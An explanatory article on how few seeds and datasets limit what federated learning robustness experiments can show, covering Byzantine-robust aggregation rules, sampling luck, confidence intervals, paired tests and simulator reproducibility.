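# Small-sample evidence in robust aggregation research: what single-seed, single-dataset federated learning experiments can and cannot show

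## How a federated robustness experiment is run, and where chance enters

Federated learning trains one shared machine learning model on data that stays with the people or organisations who hold it. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting change in the model's parameters. The server combines these changes, called updates, into a new version of the shared model and sends it out again. McMahan, Moore and colleagues introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with phones and tablets in mind. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) lists later uses including next-word prediction on Google's Gboard keyboard, credit risk prediction at WeBank, and drug discovery by a group of more than ten pharmaceutical companies.

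The server never sees the data behind an update, so it has little means of checking one. A malicious client, often called "Byzantine" in the literature, can send any numbers. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that one such client can control the result if the server takes a weighted average. The client picks the output it wants, subtracts what the other clients contribute, and divides the remainder by its own weight. Robust aggregation rules are ways of combining updates that are meant to limit this damage. "Defence" refers to these rules and to any detection or recovery methods that researchers add to them.

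Researchers rank defences mostly by simulation, in which one program simulates the server and all the clients, honest and malicious. The program makes random choices at many points. If researchers run it once per defence, or three or five times, on one or two datasets, the results depend on both the quality of the defences and the luck of those choices. How well a few runs can separate the two depends on where the randomness enters.

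### One experiment, step by step

The experimenter starts from a public dataset such as CIFAR-10, which holds 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The program divides the training images among simulated clients, and this division is called the partition. If the images are shuffled and split evenly among 100 clients, each gets 500 images with roughly the same mix of classes. Real clients differ far more in the kind and amount of data they hold, so experimenters often make the partition uneven on purpose. One method gives each client only a few classes. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a set-up in which each client holds 600 examples from two labels.

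Another common method draws the partition from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of shares that add up to one. In the usual version, the program takes each label in turn, draws one share per client, and divides that label's images accordingly. A single parameter, alpha, controls how uneven the shares are. Each of K clients receives 1/K of the label on average, whatever alpha is, and the variance of a client's share is (K − 1) / (K²(K·alpha + 1)). With ten clients, a client's share averages 10%, with a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point at alpha = 100, 9 points at alpha = 1 and 21 points at alpha = 0.1. At alpha = 0.1, one or two clients typically hold most of a label and several hold almost none. Two partitions drawn with the same small alpha can therefore look very different.

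The experimenter next marks some clients as malicious. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, call 20% of clients a common benchmark in earlier studies. The attack aims either to lower the model's accuracy on all inputs or to plant a backdoor. A backdoor is meant to make the model give the attacker's chosen label whenever an input carries a certain trigger, such as a small logo in the corner of a picture, without changing its ordinary accuracy.

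Training then proceeds in rounds of three steps:

1. The server sends the current model w to all the clients, or to a random sample of them.
2. Each of these clients trains the model on its own data for a while, arrives at a local model wᵢ, and returns the update gᵢ = wᵢ − w. Malicious clients return whatever the attack prescribes.
3. The server combines the updates into one, g, by its aggregation rule, and moves the model to w + ηg, where η is a step size.

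After the last round, the experimenter measures accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly. If the attack is a backdoor, the experimenter also measures the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test images containing the trigger that the model gives the attacker's chosen label. A good defence keeps the ASR low. A run is one complete training of the model under one configuration.

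### The aggregation rules

The usual baseline is FedAvg, the weighted mean from McMahan and colleagues' paper. The server computes g = Σ (|Dᵢ|/N)·gᵢ, where |Dᵢ| is the number of training examples at client i and N is the total over all clients.

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analysed two rules that treat each model parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle client value for each parameter. The trimmed mean drops the k largest and k smallest values and averages the rest, where k should be at least the number of malicious clients.

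Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates. It gives client i, whose update is gᵢ, the score sᵢ = Σ ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 other updates closest to gᵢ. Here n is the number of updates and f is the number of malicious ones the experimenter wants to withstand. The server then uses only the update with the lowest score. The proof behind the rule requires n > 2f + 2. MultiKrum averages the m updates with the lowest scores, so Krum is the case m = 1.

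In FLTrust, the server has its own small clean dataset, from which it computes an update g₀. Cao and colleagues define a client's trust score as the cosine similarity between its update and g₀, with negative values set to zero. The server rescales each client's update to the length of g₀, then averages the updates using the trust scores as weights.

A model with one parameter shows how the aggregation rules differ. Suppose five clients with equal amounts of data send updates of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The mean and the median are both 1.0. If the fifth client is malicious and sends 100 instead, the mean rises to 20.76 and the median stays at 1.0. The trimmed mean with k = 1 drops 0.8 and 100 and also gives 1.0. FLTrust, with a server update of 1.0, shrinks the 100 to 1.0 before averaging, and would ignore an update of −100. Krum with f = 1 scores each client by the sum of its squared distances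 to its two nearest neighbours. The malicious client scores about 19,600, the clients at 0.8 and 1.1 score 0.05, and those at 0.9 and 1.0 tie at 0.02.

The available bounds are too wide to rank such rules by proof, so simulations are still needed. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) defines a robustness coefficient as the largest possible squared distance between a rule's output and the honest clients' mean, relative to the spread of the honest updates. For ten clients, two of them malicious, its formulas give a coefficient between 1 and 7.8 for Krum and between 1.3 and 4.4 for MultiKrum with eight averaged updates. Because these ranges overlap, they do not show which rule is better even in the worst case. Bareilles and colleagues observe that practitioners prefer MultiKrum, and that preference is based on experiments.

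### The sources of variation

A seed is the number that initializes a program's random number generators. The same seed produces the same sequence of random numbers and so, in principle, the same run. What the seed controls depends on the program, and the table shows what is usual.

| Source of variation | What can differ between two runs | Does the seed usually set it? |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | The random numbers in the untrained model | Yes |
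| Batch order | The order in which each client works through its examples | Yes |
| Client sampling | Which clients take part in each round | Yes |
| Malicious clients | Which clients the attacker controls | Sometimes; some programs always take the first ones on the list |
| Partition draw | Which examples go to which client | Sometimes; some programs use a separate seed or a saved file |
| Dataset | The task itself | No |
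| Hyperparameters | Learning rate, batch size, k in the trimmed mean, f in Krum | No |
| Numerical noise | Rounding, which depends on the order of additions | Not fully |

Experimenters choose the dataset and the hyperparameters, so these are not strictly sources of chance. They belong in the list because a defence ranking can depend on them as much as on any random draw, and because readers usually want to know whether the ranking would hold under other choices.

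Two federated runs with different initial weights may pass through quite different models on the way to similar accuracy, so an attack or a defence acts on different updates in each. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition models, each model on its own 600 images, and averaged the parameters of each pair. The average was a bad model when the two had started from different seeds, but when they had started from the same seed, it did better on the full training set than either model alone. Averaging works in federated learning because all clients start each round from the same model.

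The partition has a longer-lasting effect than the order of batches because clients keep the same data in every round. Its effect also depends on which clients are malicious. Suppose that at alpha = 0.1 two clients hold most of the truck pictures. If both are malicious, a defence that excludes them also deprives the model of most truck pictures. If both are honest, their updates look unlike everyone else's, and a defence that filters out outliers may exclude them by mistake. Raj P V and colleagues write that the same defence can behave very differently depending on the partition, and that most studies try only one uneven setting. They give no measurements for the first claim, but the truck example suggests how it could happen.

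A program run with "five seeds" may draw a new partition and a new set of malicious clients for each seed, or it may only reshuffle the batches over one partition, with the same twenty attackers holding the same images each time. Results from the second kind of program will tend to vary less, and they are not evidence about other partitions.

A shared seed also does not guarantee that two defences get the same random choices. In the pseudocode for FLTrust, the server draws random batches from its own dataset in every round, which a FedAvg server does not do. If the program uses one generator for all its random choices, these extra draws shift every later number, and from the second round on FLTrust samples different clients than FedAvg does under the same seed. The experimenter also has to sample the server's clean dataset, which can have fewer than 100 examples.

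### Why robustness scatters more than ordinary accuracy

All of this applies to some degree to any machine learning experiment. Averaging dampens small changes, since a change in one update shifts the mean by less, but a rule that selects among updates does not have this property.

The tie in the five-number example shows this. If the client at 0.8 sends 0.8001 instead, the score of its neighbour at 0.9 falls just below 0.02, and Krum outputs 0.9. If it sends 0.7999, the same score rises just above 0.02, and Krum outputs 1.0. A difference of 0.0002 in one client's number moves the output by 0.1, five hundred times as much, even though Krum doesn't select that client in either case. The same change would move the mean by 0.00004.

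*Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (Gillespie, 2026) proves the general version for MultiKrum, which averages m selected updates. When scores tie, an arbitrarily small change in one update can swap one selected update for another, and the output jumps by Δ/m, where Δ is the distance between the two. Averaging five updates makes the jump a fifth as large as in Krum, which selects only one. A difference in the last stored digit is enough to cause the swap. When Gillespie ran a version of the rule in ordinary floating-point arithmetic and changed only the order of the additions, the outputs diverged.

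The lemma concerns a single aggregation, and exact ties must be rare among models with millions of parameters. But a run has many rounds, and a near-tie is enough to cause a swap if the disturbance is slightly larger, as it is when the batches come in a different order. Each swap also changes the model from which all clients start the next round. On an uneven partition the honest updates lie far apart, so Δ is large. Only repeated runs can show how far the final accuracy moves.

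Relying on one client per round lowers accuracy even on average. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) compared aggregation rules on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients and data split unevenly among them. Krum reached 46.9% accuracy, against 86.2% for MultiKrum and 86.6% for the plain mean.

Under attack the possible loss is much larger. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, an attack built specifically against Krum raised a digit-recognition model's error rate from 0.10 to 0.90, the rate expected from guessing among ten digits. Das and Sen (2026), in *Dynamic Meta-Layer Aggregation for Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, left Krum out of their comparison, reasoning that a single wrong selection "collapses accuracy to near-zero". Rules that do not select can also lose accuracy abruptly. In Das and Sen's tests on handwritten digits, FedAvg's accuracy was about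 93% with 40% of clients malicious, and 3 or 4% with 60 to 65% malicious.

A configuration close to such a cliff may lose nearly all its accuracy under one seed and train normally under another. Repeated runs would then form two clusters, one near normal accuracy and one near the bottom. Suppose that four runs end at 85% and one at 10%. Their mean is 70%, which none of the runs came near, and their standard deviation is 34 points. A paper based on a single run would report either 85% or 10%, and its readers could not tell that the other outcome existed. The mechanism makes this pattern plausible, but the direct evidence for it here is thin because Das and Sen report no accuracy figures for Krum, from either single or repeated runs.

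### An unlucky draw of clients

Client sampling is the only source of random variation whose size can be calculated without training a model. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws 10 clients at random each round, an average of two of those drawn are malicious. The probability of drawing exactly x malicious clients in a round is C(20, x)·C(80, 10 − x) / C(100, 10), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

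Krum's proof requires n > 2f + 2, so with ten updates it covers at most three malicious ones. The formula gives four or more malicious updates in about 11% of rounds and five or more in about 2.5%. With five, the median and the trimmed mean also lose their protection. The median of ten values is the midpoint of the fifth and sixth, and five malicious values at one end of the sorted list include one of those two. The trimmed mean can drop at most four values from each end, which leaves one malicious value in the average.

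At a rate of 2.5%, a run of 100 rounds contains two or three such rounds on average, and the number varies widely from run to run.

| Rounds with at least five malicious clients, out of 100 | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 22% |
| 4 | 14% |
| 5 or more | 11% |

Although every run has the same nominal setting of 20% malicious clients, about one in twelve has no round in which half the updates are malicious, and about one in nine has five or more such rounds. If a paper runs each of two defences once, without using the same random draws for both, one defence may face no such rounds and the other six. Timing probably matters too, since the model has no time to recover from a bad round just before the final measurement.

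The effect of client sampling depends heavily on the design. Khan and colleagues distinguish deployments with many small devices, where the server picks a tiny fraction of clients each round, from those with up to about a hundred organisations, where all take part every round. With full participation, every round contains exactly 20 malicious clients out of 100, so sampling adds no variation. If the server instead draws 50 of the 100 clients per round, the number of malicious clients still varies, but they can never make up half the sample because only 20 exist.

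Scatter from client sampling also nearly vanishes when the share of malicious clients is low. If 1% of a large population is malicious, a draw of ten clients would contain five or more malicious ones about once in 40 million rounds. Sampling thus causes the most scatter in experiments that combine a large share of malicious clients with a small draw, and the common benchmark of 20% is well within that range. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that the shares usual in the literature are unrealistic for large deployments, because an attacker with 25% of Gboard's roughly one billion installations would control 250 million phones.

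## What can be calculated from one, three, six or fifteen runs

Suppose a paper claims that a defence always keeps accuracy above 80% against a certain attack when 20% of clients are malicious. A single run that ends at 10% refutes this claim if the run used the stated setting and the code is correct, though the defence may still usually work. A single run that ends at 85% establishes much less, because a defence that fails in half of all runs would still stay above 80% in the other half.

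### Runs without a failure

Doctors face the same problem when they give a new treatment to a few patients and see no serious side effect. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the highest event rate that such a result leaves open, and their argument carries over to defences. If a defence fails in a share p of runs and the runs are independent, n runs in a row succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit:

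p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If no run fails, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true failure rate is 95% for one run, 63% for three, 45% for five, 39% for six, 26% for ten and 18% for fifteen. If the true rate were above the limit, that number of runs would include at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Lowering the limit to 5% takes 59 runs without a failure.

A limit of 63% means that three good runs cannot rule out a failure rate that high, not that such a rate is likely. Carter and Woolson warn against calling a treatment harmless on such evidence, but they also give an example of what a small sample can show. At a certain dose, the cancer drug cisplatin causes permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients take it with a protective treatment and none loses hearing, the rate with the treatment is below 31% at 90% confidence. Seven good runs could likewise show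 that a defence fails less often than an undefended model known to fail in a third of runs.

Once a run has failed, the same binomial reasoning gives a two-sided range for the failure rate, called the Clopper–Pearson interval. With one failure in five runs, the 95% interval is 0.5% to 72%. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning in language models, uses this type of interval for its success rates.

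Counting failures also discards information, since a run at 79% and a run at 10% both count as one failure. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which compares two kinds of agents in a grid-world game, finds that a run's final success rate is easy to measure reliably, but a yes-or-no verdict on whether the agent has acquired a task is hard to reach reliably. Comparing the scores themselves, where possible, usually takes fewer runs.

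### The chance of ranking two defences wrongly

Let δ be the true mean difference between a better and a worse defence, and σ the standard deviation of that difference across pairs of runs. If the differences are normally distributed, their mean over n independent pairs is also normal, with mean δ and standard deviation σ/√n. The worse defence appears better when this mean falls below zero, which happens with probability Φ(−√n·δ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

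| Runs per defence | δ = σ/4 | δ = σ/2 | δ = σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 31% | 16% |
| 3 | 33% | 19% | 4% |
| 5 | 29% | 13% | 1.3% |
| 6 | 27% | 11% | 0.7% |
| 15 | 17% | 3% | under 0.01% |

The middle column would apply if one defence were on average 2 points more accurate than its rival and the difference had a standard deviation of 4 points across runs. Each defence would then need 11 runs to bring the risk of ranking the two in the wrong order below 5%.

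Bouthillier et al. (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, propose comparing two methods by the probability that one beats the other in a single run, and calling an improvement meaningful if that probability is at least 75%. At this threshold, δ = 0.67σ in the formula above, so three-run comparisons rank the two methods in the wrong order 12% of the time and five-run comparisons 7% of the time. They also simulated the common practice of declaring a winner when one run beats another by a typical published margin. With the variances they measured on five tasks, this practice gave about 10% false positives and missed about 75% of the meaningful improvements.

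The formula assumes that results are normally distributed. Bouthillier and colleagues found that a normal distribution described the fluctuations in their tasks well, but their training runs had no attackers. Even without attackers, the distribution can be lopsided. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, examined a public collection of 1,000 small image classifiers that differ only in their seed. Most had accuracies around 49%, but the worst was 8 points below the median.

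The formula can be badly wrong when outcomes fall into two clusters, as is plausible near a robustness cliff. Suppose that defence A reaches 85% in four-fifths of runs and 10% in the rest, and that defence B always reaches 75%. B is better by 5 points on average, and σ is 30 points. The formula gives a 43% chance of ranking them in the wrong order with one run and 39% with three. In fact, A comes out ahead whenever none of its runs fails, which happens 80% of the time with one run and 51% with three. In that three-run case, all of A's results are 85%, so the data give no sign that it can fail. Knopov and Shvai therefore advise inspecting individual runs and treating the failure rate as a separate quantity. They add that a short pilot without failures cannot rule out rare ones.

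### Standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval

Experimenters do not know σ, so they estimate it with s, the standard deviation of their own runs. s measures how far individual runs scatter, and it does not systematically shrink as runs are added. The standard error, s/√n, measures how precisely the runs determine the mean. *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* (Habibzadeh, 2025) gives the example of 36 people whose blood sugar has a standard deviation of 30 mg/dL. The standard error of their mean is 30/√36 = 5 mg/dL.

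The "± 2" in a table entry such as "85 ± 2" could be a standard deviation or a standard error, and Habibzadeh notes that many authors choose the standard error to make their data look less variable. Even a correctly labelled standard error is easy to misread, because the mean plus or minus one standard error is a 68% confidence interval in large samples but only a 58% interval with three observations (Motulsky, 2014, *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics*).

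A 95% confidence interval for the mean is the observed mean ± t·s/√n. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which allows for the error in s. The table gives the half-width of this interval in units of s, along with a 95% interval for the true standard deviation σ. Both intervals assume normality.

| Runs | t | Half-width for the mean | Interval for σ |
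|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 8.98 s | 0.45 s to 31.9 s |
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.48 s | 0.52 s to 6.3 s |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.24 s | 0.60 s to 2.9 s |
| 6 | 2.57 | 1.05 s | 0.62 s to 2.5 s |
| 15 | 2.14 | 0.55 s | 0.73 s to 1.6 s |

A single run gives no standard deviation and therefore no confidence interval. For the same sample standard deviation, going from three runs to six cuts the half-width of the 95% interval by 58%. The √n term alone would cut it by 29%, and the rest comes from estimating the standard deviation more reliably. Three runs that agree within a point are weak evidence of a stable defence, because the true standard deviation may be six times the one calculated from them.

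Federated experiments produce enough scatter for these widths to matter. *When Does Trust Help?* (2026), a comparison of backdoor defences, reports scatter between seeds of 0.10 to 0.31 in its stress tests, on measures that run from 0 to 1. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the 95% interval extends 0.50 on either side of the mean after three runs and 0.21 after six.

### Runs that share their luck

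In all of these formulas, n counts independent runs. Runs that share a partition and a set of malicious clients are independent only as repeats of that one configuration, and for any wider conclusion they are correlated. Bouthillier and colleagues give the variance of the mean of k runs whose results have an average correlation ρ:

σ²/k + ((k − 1)/k)·ρσ²

As k grows, the first term shrinks and the second approaches ρσ². At ρ = 0.5, fifteen runs are equivalent to 1.9 independent runs, and adding more runs cannot raise that number above two.

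Bouthillier and colleagues repeated training up to 100 times, changing only the initial weights. The mean of those runs was at best as precise as the mean of two runs in which everything varied, including the hyperparameter search. Varying everything except that search took no more computation and made the mean as precise as that of 2 to 100 runs in which the search varied too, depending on the task.

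Correlated runs also resemble one another, so s comes out too small. Nadeau and Bengio's correction replaces the usual variance of the mean, s²/n, with s²·(1/n + ρ/(1 − ρ)). *Beyond Differences* (2026) applies it in a study of treatment-effect estimates. With five runs and ρ = 0.2, the corrected standard error is 1.5 times the usual one. The experimenter cannot estimate ρ from runs on a single partition and has to get it from elsewhere.

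Knopov and Shvai note that if a particular test collection happens to favour one method, more runs do not shrink that advantage, and the variation between runs does not reveal it. How researchers divide a budget of runs among datasets, partitions and seeds therefore matters as much as the size of the budget.

### Tests on paired runs

In a paired comparison, the experimenter runs two defences on the same seeds, partitions and malicious clients, and analyses the differences. The percentage accuracies below are invented for illustration.

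| Seed | Defence A | Defence B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 82 | 2 |
| 2 | 71 | 68 | 3 |
| 3 | 79 | 75 | 4 |
| Mean | 78 | 75 | 3 |
| Standard deviation | 6.6 | 7.0 | 1.0 |

Ignoring the pairing gives a 95% interval for the difference of about −12 to +18 points. The paired interval is 3 ± 2.48, or 0.5 to 5.5 points. It is narrower because subtracting one defence's result from the other's on each seed removes the variation they share, and seed 2 was hard for both.

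The gain from pairing depends on the correlation r between the two defences' scores, since σ² = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2r·σ_A·σ_B. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) stresses that a negative correlation makes pairing less efficient than independent runs, and that correlation is likely to be weak when the seed controls different random processes in the two methods. Knopov and Shvai found correlations of −0.23 and −0.44 in two comparisons, but with ten pairs in each, they could not distinguish either from zero. Pairing also leaves fewer degrees of freedom for estimating the scatter. With three runs per defence, t is 4.30 for a paired analysis and about 2.78 for an unpaired one, so pairing tends to narrow the interval only once r is a little above 0.5.

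A significance test turns the differences into a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no true difference. By convention, researchers call a result significant if p is below 0.05. Three tests are common for paired runs:

- The paired t-test divides the mean difference by its standard error. In the example this gives 3/0.58 = 5.2, and p = 0.035.
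- The sign test counts only which defence won on each seed. If wins and losses are equally likely, all n seeds favour the same defence with probability 2·(1/2)ⁿ = 2^(1−n). In the example p = 0.25.
- The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. It compares this sum with the sums under all 2ⁿ possible assignments of signs. In the example p is again 0.25.

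With n seeds, the smallest two-sided p-value that either the sign test or the exact Wilcoxon signed-rank test can give is 2^(1−n). Three seeds therefore cannot give a p-value below 0.25, nor five seeds one below 0.0625, however large the differences are. Six seeds can give 0.031, but only if all six differences have the same sign. If one difference has the opposite sign, the sign test gives 0.22 and the Wilcoxon test gives at least 0.0625, the value when that difference is the smallest. With fifteen seeds, the sign test stays below 0.05 with up to three reversals (p = 0.035 for three). The usual sign test leaves out ties, so each tie reduces n by one.

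The t-test has no such floor on its p-value because it assumes that the differences are normally distributed, which three numbers cannot confirm. *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics* (2026), a study of how to reduce training computation, reports both kinds of result for eight settings with three seeds each, and states the 0.25 floor. This seems right, because readers can then see how much of the conclusion depends on assuming normality. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) notes that classical tests typically assume larger samples than deep learning experiments provide, since these often use one dataset and a few seeds. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) show that a test's actual error rates can differ from its nominal ones when its assumptions don't hold.

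The tests that don't assume normality have other conditions. *Probe with Participation Trophies* uses a relative of the Wilcoxon test that flips the signs of the raw differences, and explains that equal means are not enough to justify it. The differences must also be symmetric about zero, or the two scores in each pair must be interchangeable. Suppose that A beats B by 10 points in 80% of runs and loses by 40 points in the rest. Their means are equal, yet A wins on all six seeds 26% of the time. When that happens, all of these tests give p = 0.031 except the t-test, where p is practically zero. The sign test's result would correctly indicate that A usually wins, but it would be wrong to conclude that A has higher average accuracy.

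Small samples also miss most real differences. If the true difference δ is σ/2, a paired t-test reaches significance only 8% of the time with three seeds and about 44% with fifteen. For an 80% chance of significance (80% power), three seeds need a true difference of 3.3σ. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends running a pilot of, say, ten seeds to estimate s and choosing the smallest improvement Δ worth detecting. The usual approximation for the number of seeds needed for 80% power is n = 7.85·(s/Δ)². For Δ = s/2 it gives 32 seeds, and an exact calculation gives 34. In *Memory or a Clock?*, detecting a 5-point gap in final success takes 43 seeds. Evaluating each trained agent three times instead of once lowers this only to 36, because most of the variation comes from training.

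### Picking the best

The calculations so far concern two defences that the experimenter chose before seeing any results. A paper that compares five and highlights the winner needs a further correction, because the highest score is partly due to luck. If five defences are equally good and their scores are independent and normal, the highest of five single-run scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the true mean. With a standard deviation of 3 points, the winner's score is on average 3.5 points too high and 2 points above the runner-up's, although the defences are equally good. Averaging over three runs reduces the 3.5-point overestimate to 2.0 points, and averaging over fifteen reduces it to 0.9.

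Tuning has the same effect. Suppose researchers try their new defence with five hyperparameter settings, report the best result, and run the baseline once. If all six configurations are equally good, the new defence beats the baseline five times out of six. For the same reason, the most damaging of several attacks in a single set of runs tends to look more damaging than it is. Rerunning the selected configuration with new seeds removes the bias.

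### Many comparisons

Significance tests have a similar problem. If two equally good defences are compared in 20 independent tests, say four attacks on five datasets, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. Holm's correction, a common remedy, requires the smallest of m p-values to be at most 0.05/m, the next smallest at most 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. *Probe with Participation Trophies* applies this correction within seven groups of 10 to 150 tests.

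This correction rules out most small designs that use the sign test, because the number of seeds limits how small the test's p-value can be. With six seeds, the smallest possible p-value is 0.031, which already misses the threshold of 0.025 for two comparisons. Ten seeds can support up to 25 comparisons, provided that all ten seeds agree in some of them. The t-test can still produce a small enough p-value with three or six seeds, but those values depend on the far tails of the distribution, where the normality assumption is least certain.

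Adding seeds until the result becomes significant is a less visible form of multiple testing. Motulsky simulated 10,000 experiments, each comparing two groups of five observations drawn from the same distribution. If p was above 0.05, he added five observations to each group, and if it was still above 0.05, he added five more. The share of false positives rose from 5% to 13%. Fixing the number of seeds in advance avoids this increase.

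When power is low, a significant result is more likely to be false. Motulsky considers a field in which 10% of the tested ideas work. With 80% power, 36% of the significant results are false. With the 8% power of three seeds at δ = σ/2, the same calculation gives 84%. The 10% is an assumption, and nobody knows the corresponding figure for new defences, but lower power increases the share of false results whatever that figure is.

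### Showing that two defences are equally good

A large p-value doesn't show that two defences perform equally well, although many papers conclude from one that a defence needing less computation performs "on par" with one needing more. Motulsky illustrates the problem with two invented experiments that both give p = 0.6. In the first, with 50 observations per group, the means are 1,000 and 990, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −30 to 50, so any true difference is probably small. In the second, with three observations per group, the interval runs from −177 to 277, so the true difference could be large in either direction.

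An equivalence test reverses the usual null hypothesis by assuming that a meaningful difference exists. The experimenter first fixes a margin M, the smallest difference that would matter in practice. The test must then reject both the hypothesis that the true difference is M or more in one direction and the hypothesis that it is M or more in the other. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie entirely between −M and M. With three paired runs, this interval extends 1.69 s to either side of the mean, so even an observed mean difference of exactly zero cannot establish equivalence within a smaller margin. The figures are 0.82 s for six runs and 0.45 s for fifteen.

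Knopov and Shvai apply an equivalence test to two ways of training an image model, with two runs each. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on how well it separates familiar from unfamiliar images, and counted a difference of up to 0.01 in either direction as equivalent. The mean scores were 0.702 and 0.708, but the 90% interval for the difference ran from −0.032 to 0.043, almost four times as wide as the permitted range, so the test did not establish equivalence. In a simulation with the same scatter, two runs per training method established equivalence only about 3% of the time, even when the methods were identical.

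For independent runs of two identical methods, their formula for 80% power gives roughly n = 17·(τ/M)² runs per method, where τ is the standard deviation of a single run's score and M is the margin, plus about one run because τ is estimated. Their example needs 12 runs per method, or about 42 if the true difference were the observed 0.0056 instead of zero. A language task with unstable training and a standard deviation of 6 points would need 636 runs per method for a margin of one point.

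Pilot runs make such planning possible but tend to underestimate how many runs are needed. When Knopov and Shvai estimated τ from pilots of five runs per method, the experiments they planned succeeded in 60 to 66% of cases instead of the intended 80%. Most pilots underestimated the scatter, partly because they missed the rare bad seeds. Planning with an upper confidence bound on the scatter raised the success rate to 78 to 80% but required about one and a half times as many runs.

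In two of their other comparisons, one between two training algorithms and the other between two versions of a network, they used ten matched pairs each and established equivalence within one percentage point of accuracy. When they reanalysed every possible subset of three pairs, only 3% of the subsets in the first comparison and 7% in the second led to the same conclusion.

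## The same seed run ten times: the Flower and BlazeFL simulators

In principle, the same seed gives the same run. In *BlazeFL* (April 2026), Azuma and Nishio tested whether this holds for federated simulations. They ran one experiment ten times in each of four configurations. Two used Flower, a widely used open-source simulator, and two used their own simulator, BlazeFL.

### Ten repeats with 32 clients in parallel

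Both programs save time by training many simulated clients at once on one machine. In this test, 32 clients trained in parallel on a workstation with a graphics processor (GPU). The CIFAR-10 dataset was divided among 100 clients, each holding 500 images from two classes. In every round, the selected clients made five passes over their data, and the server combined their updates by FedAvg. Training stopped after five rounds. Azuma and Nishio timed four networks, from a small convolutional one to the 101-layer ResNet-101, but do not say which one they used to test repeatability.

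| Configuration | Standard deviation of final accuracy over ten runs | Same global model in every round? |
|---|---|---|
| Flower, no seed set | 1.24 points | No |
| Flower, global seed | 0.18 points | No |
| BlazeFL, clients as separate processes | 0.00 points | Yes |
| BlazeFL, clients as threads of one process | 0.00 points | Yes |

For the last column, Azuma and Nishio computed a SHA-256 hash of the global model in each round. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and it almost certainly changes if even one bit of the file changes. This check is much stricter than comparing accuracies, because quite different models can have similar scores. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained 100 non-federated CIFAR-10 classifiers with different random choices. Their accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.26 points, but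 pairs of classifiers disagreed on an average of about 10.7% of the test images.

Assuming normality, the 95% interval for Flower's standard deviation is 0.12 to 0.33 points with a seed and 0.85 to 2.26 points without one. Setting the seed clearly removed most of the scatter, about 98% of the variance if the two estimated standard deviations are taken at face value. Azuma and Nishio do not list what varied between the unseeded runs, so their standard deviation of 1.24 points may not include the effect of drawing a new partition.

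They also ran BlazeFL's thread mode with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 clients in parallel. The hashes matched in all five rounds, and the final accuracy was 20.53% every time. Guessing would give 10%, so the models in this benchmark had barely begun to learn.

### Random numbers that depend on scheduling

A seed fixes the sequence of random numbers, but not which client receives which number. Suppose clients A and B share a generator whose sequence begins 0.37, 0.95, 0.73, 0.60. If A draws two numbers before B starts, it gets 0.37 and 0.95. If the two take turns, A gets 0.37 and 0.73, and may then work through its images in a different order. The order of the draws depends on how the operating system schedules the clients, which varies with what else the machine is doing.

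Running clients in separate processes does not necessarily solve the problem. If a process trains several clients in succession, the random numbers each client receives depend on which clients came before it. Order can also matter outside simulations. Prigent, Keahey and colleagues point out in *On the Reproducibility Challenges of Federated Learning* that even with a fixed seed, the order in which clients connect to the server may affect which ones it selects.

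In the seeded Flower runs, Azuma and Nishio set the seeds of Python, NumPy and PyTorch during client setup. This should remove most of the dependence on scheduling, but it does not affect the arithmetic the server performs afterwards.

### Sums that depend on the order of arrival

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of addition can change the sum. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. The same thing happens in standard 64-bit arithmetic at about the sixteenth digit. Adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in that order gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding them in reverse order gives 0.6.

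Flower's simulator passes updates to the server in the order clients finish, and FedAvg adds them in that order. Two runs can therefore start from the same seed, compute identical updates in the first round, and still produce averages that differ in the last digits.

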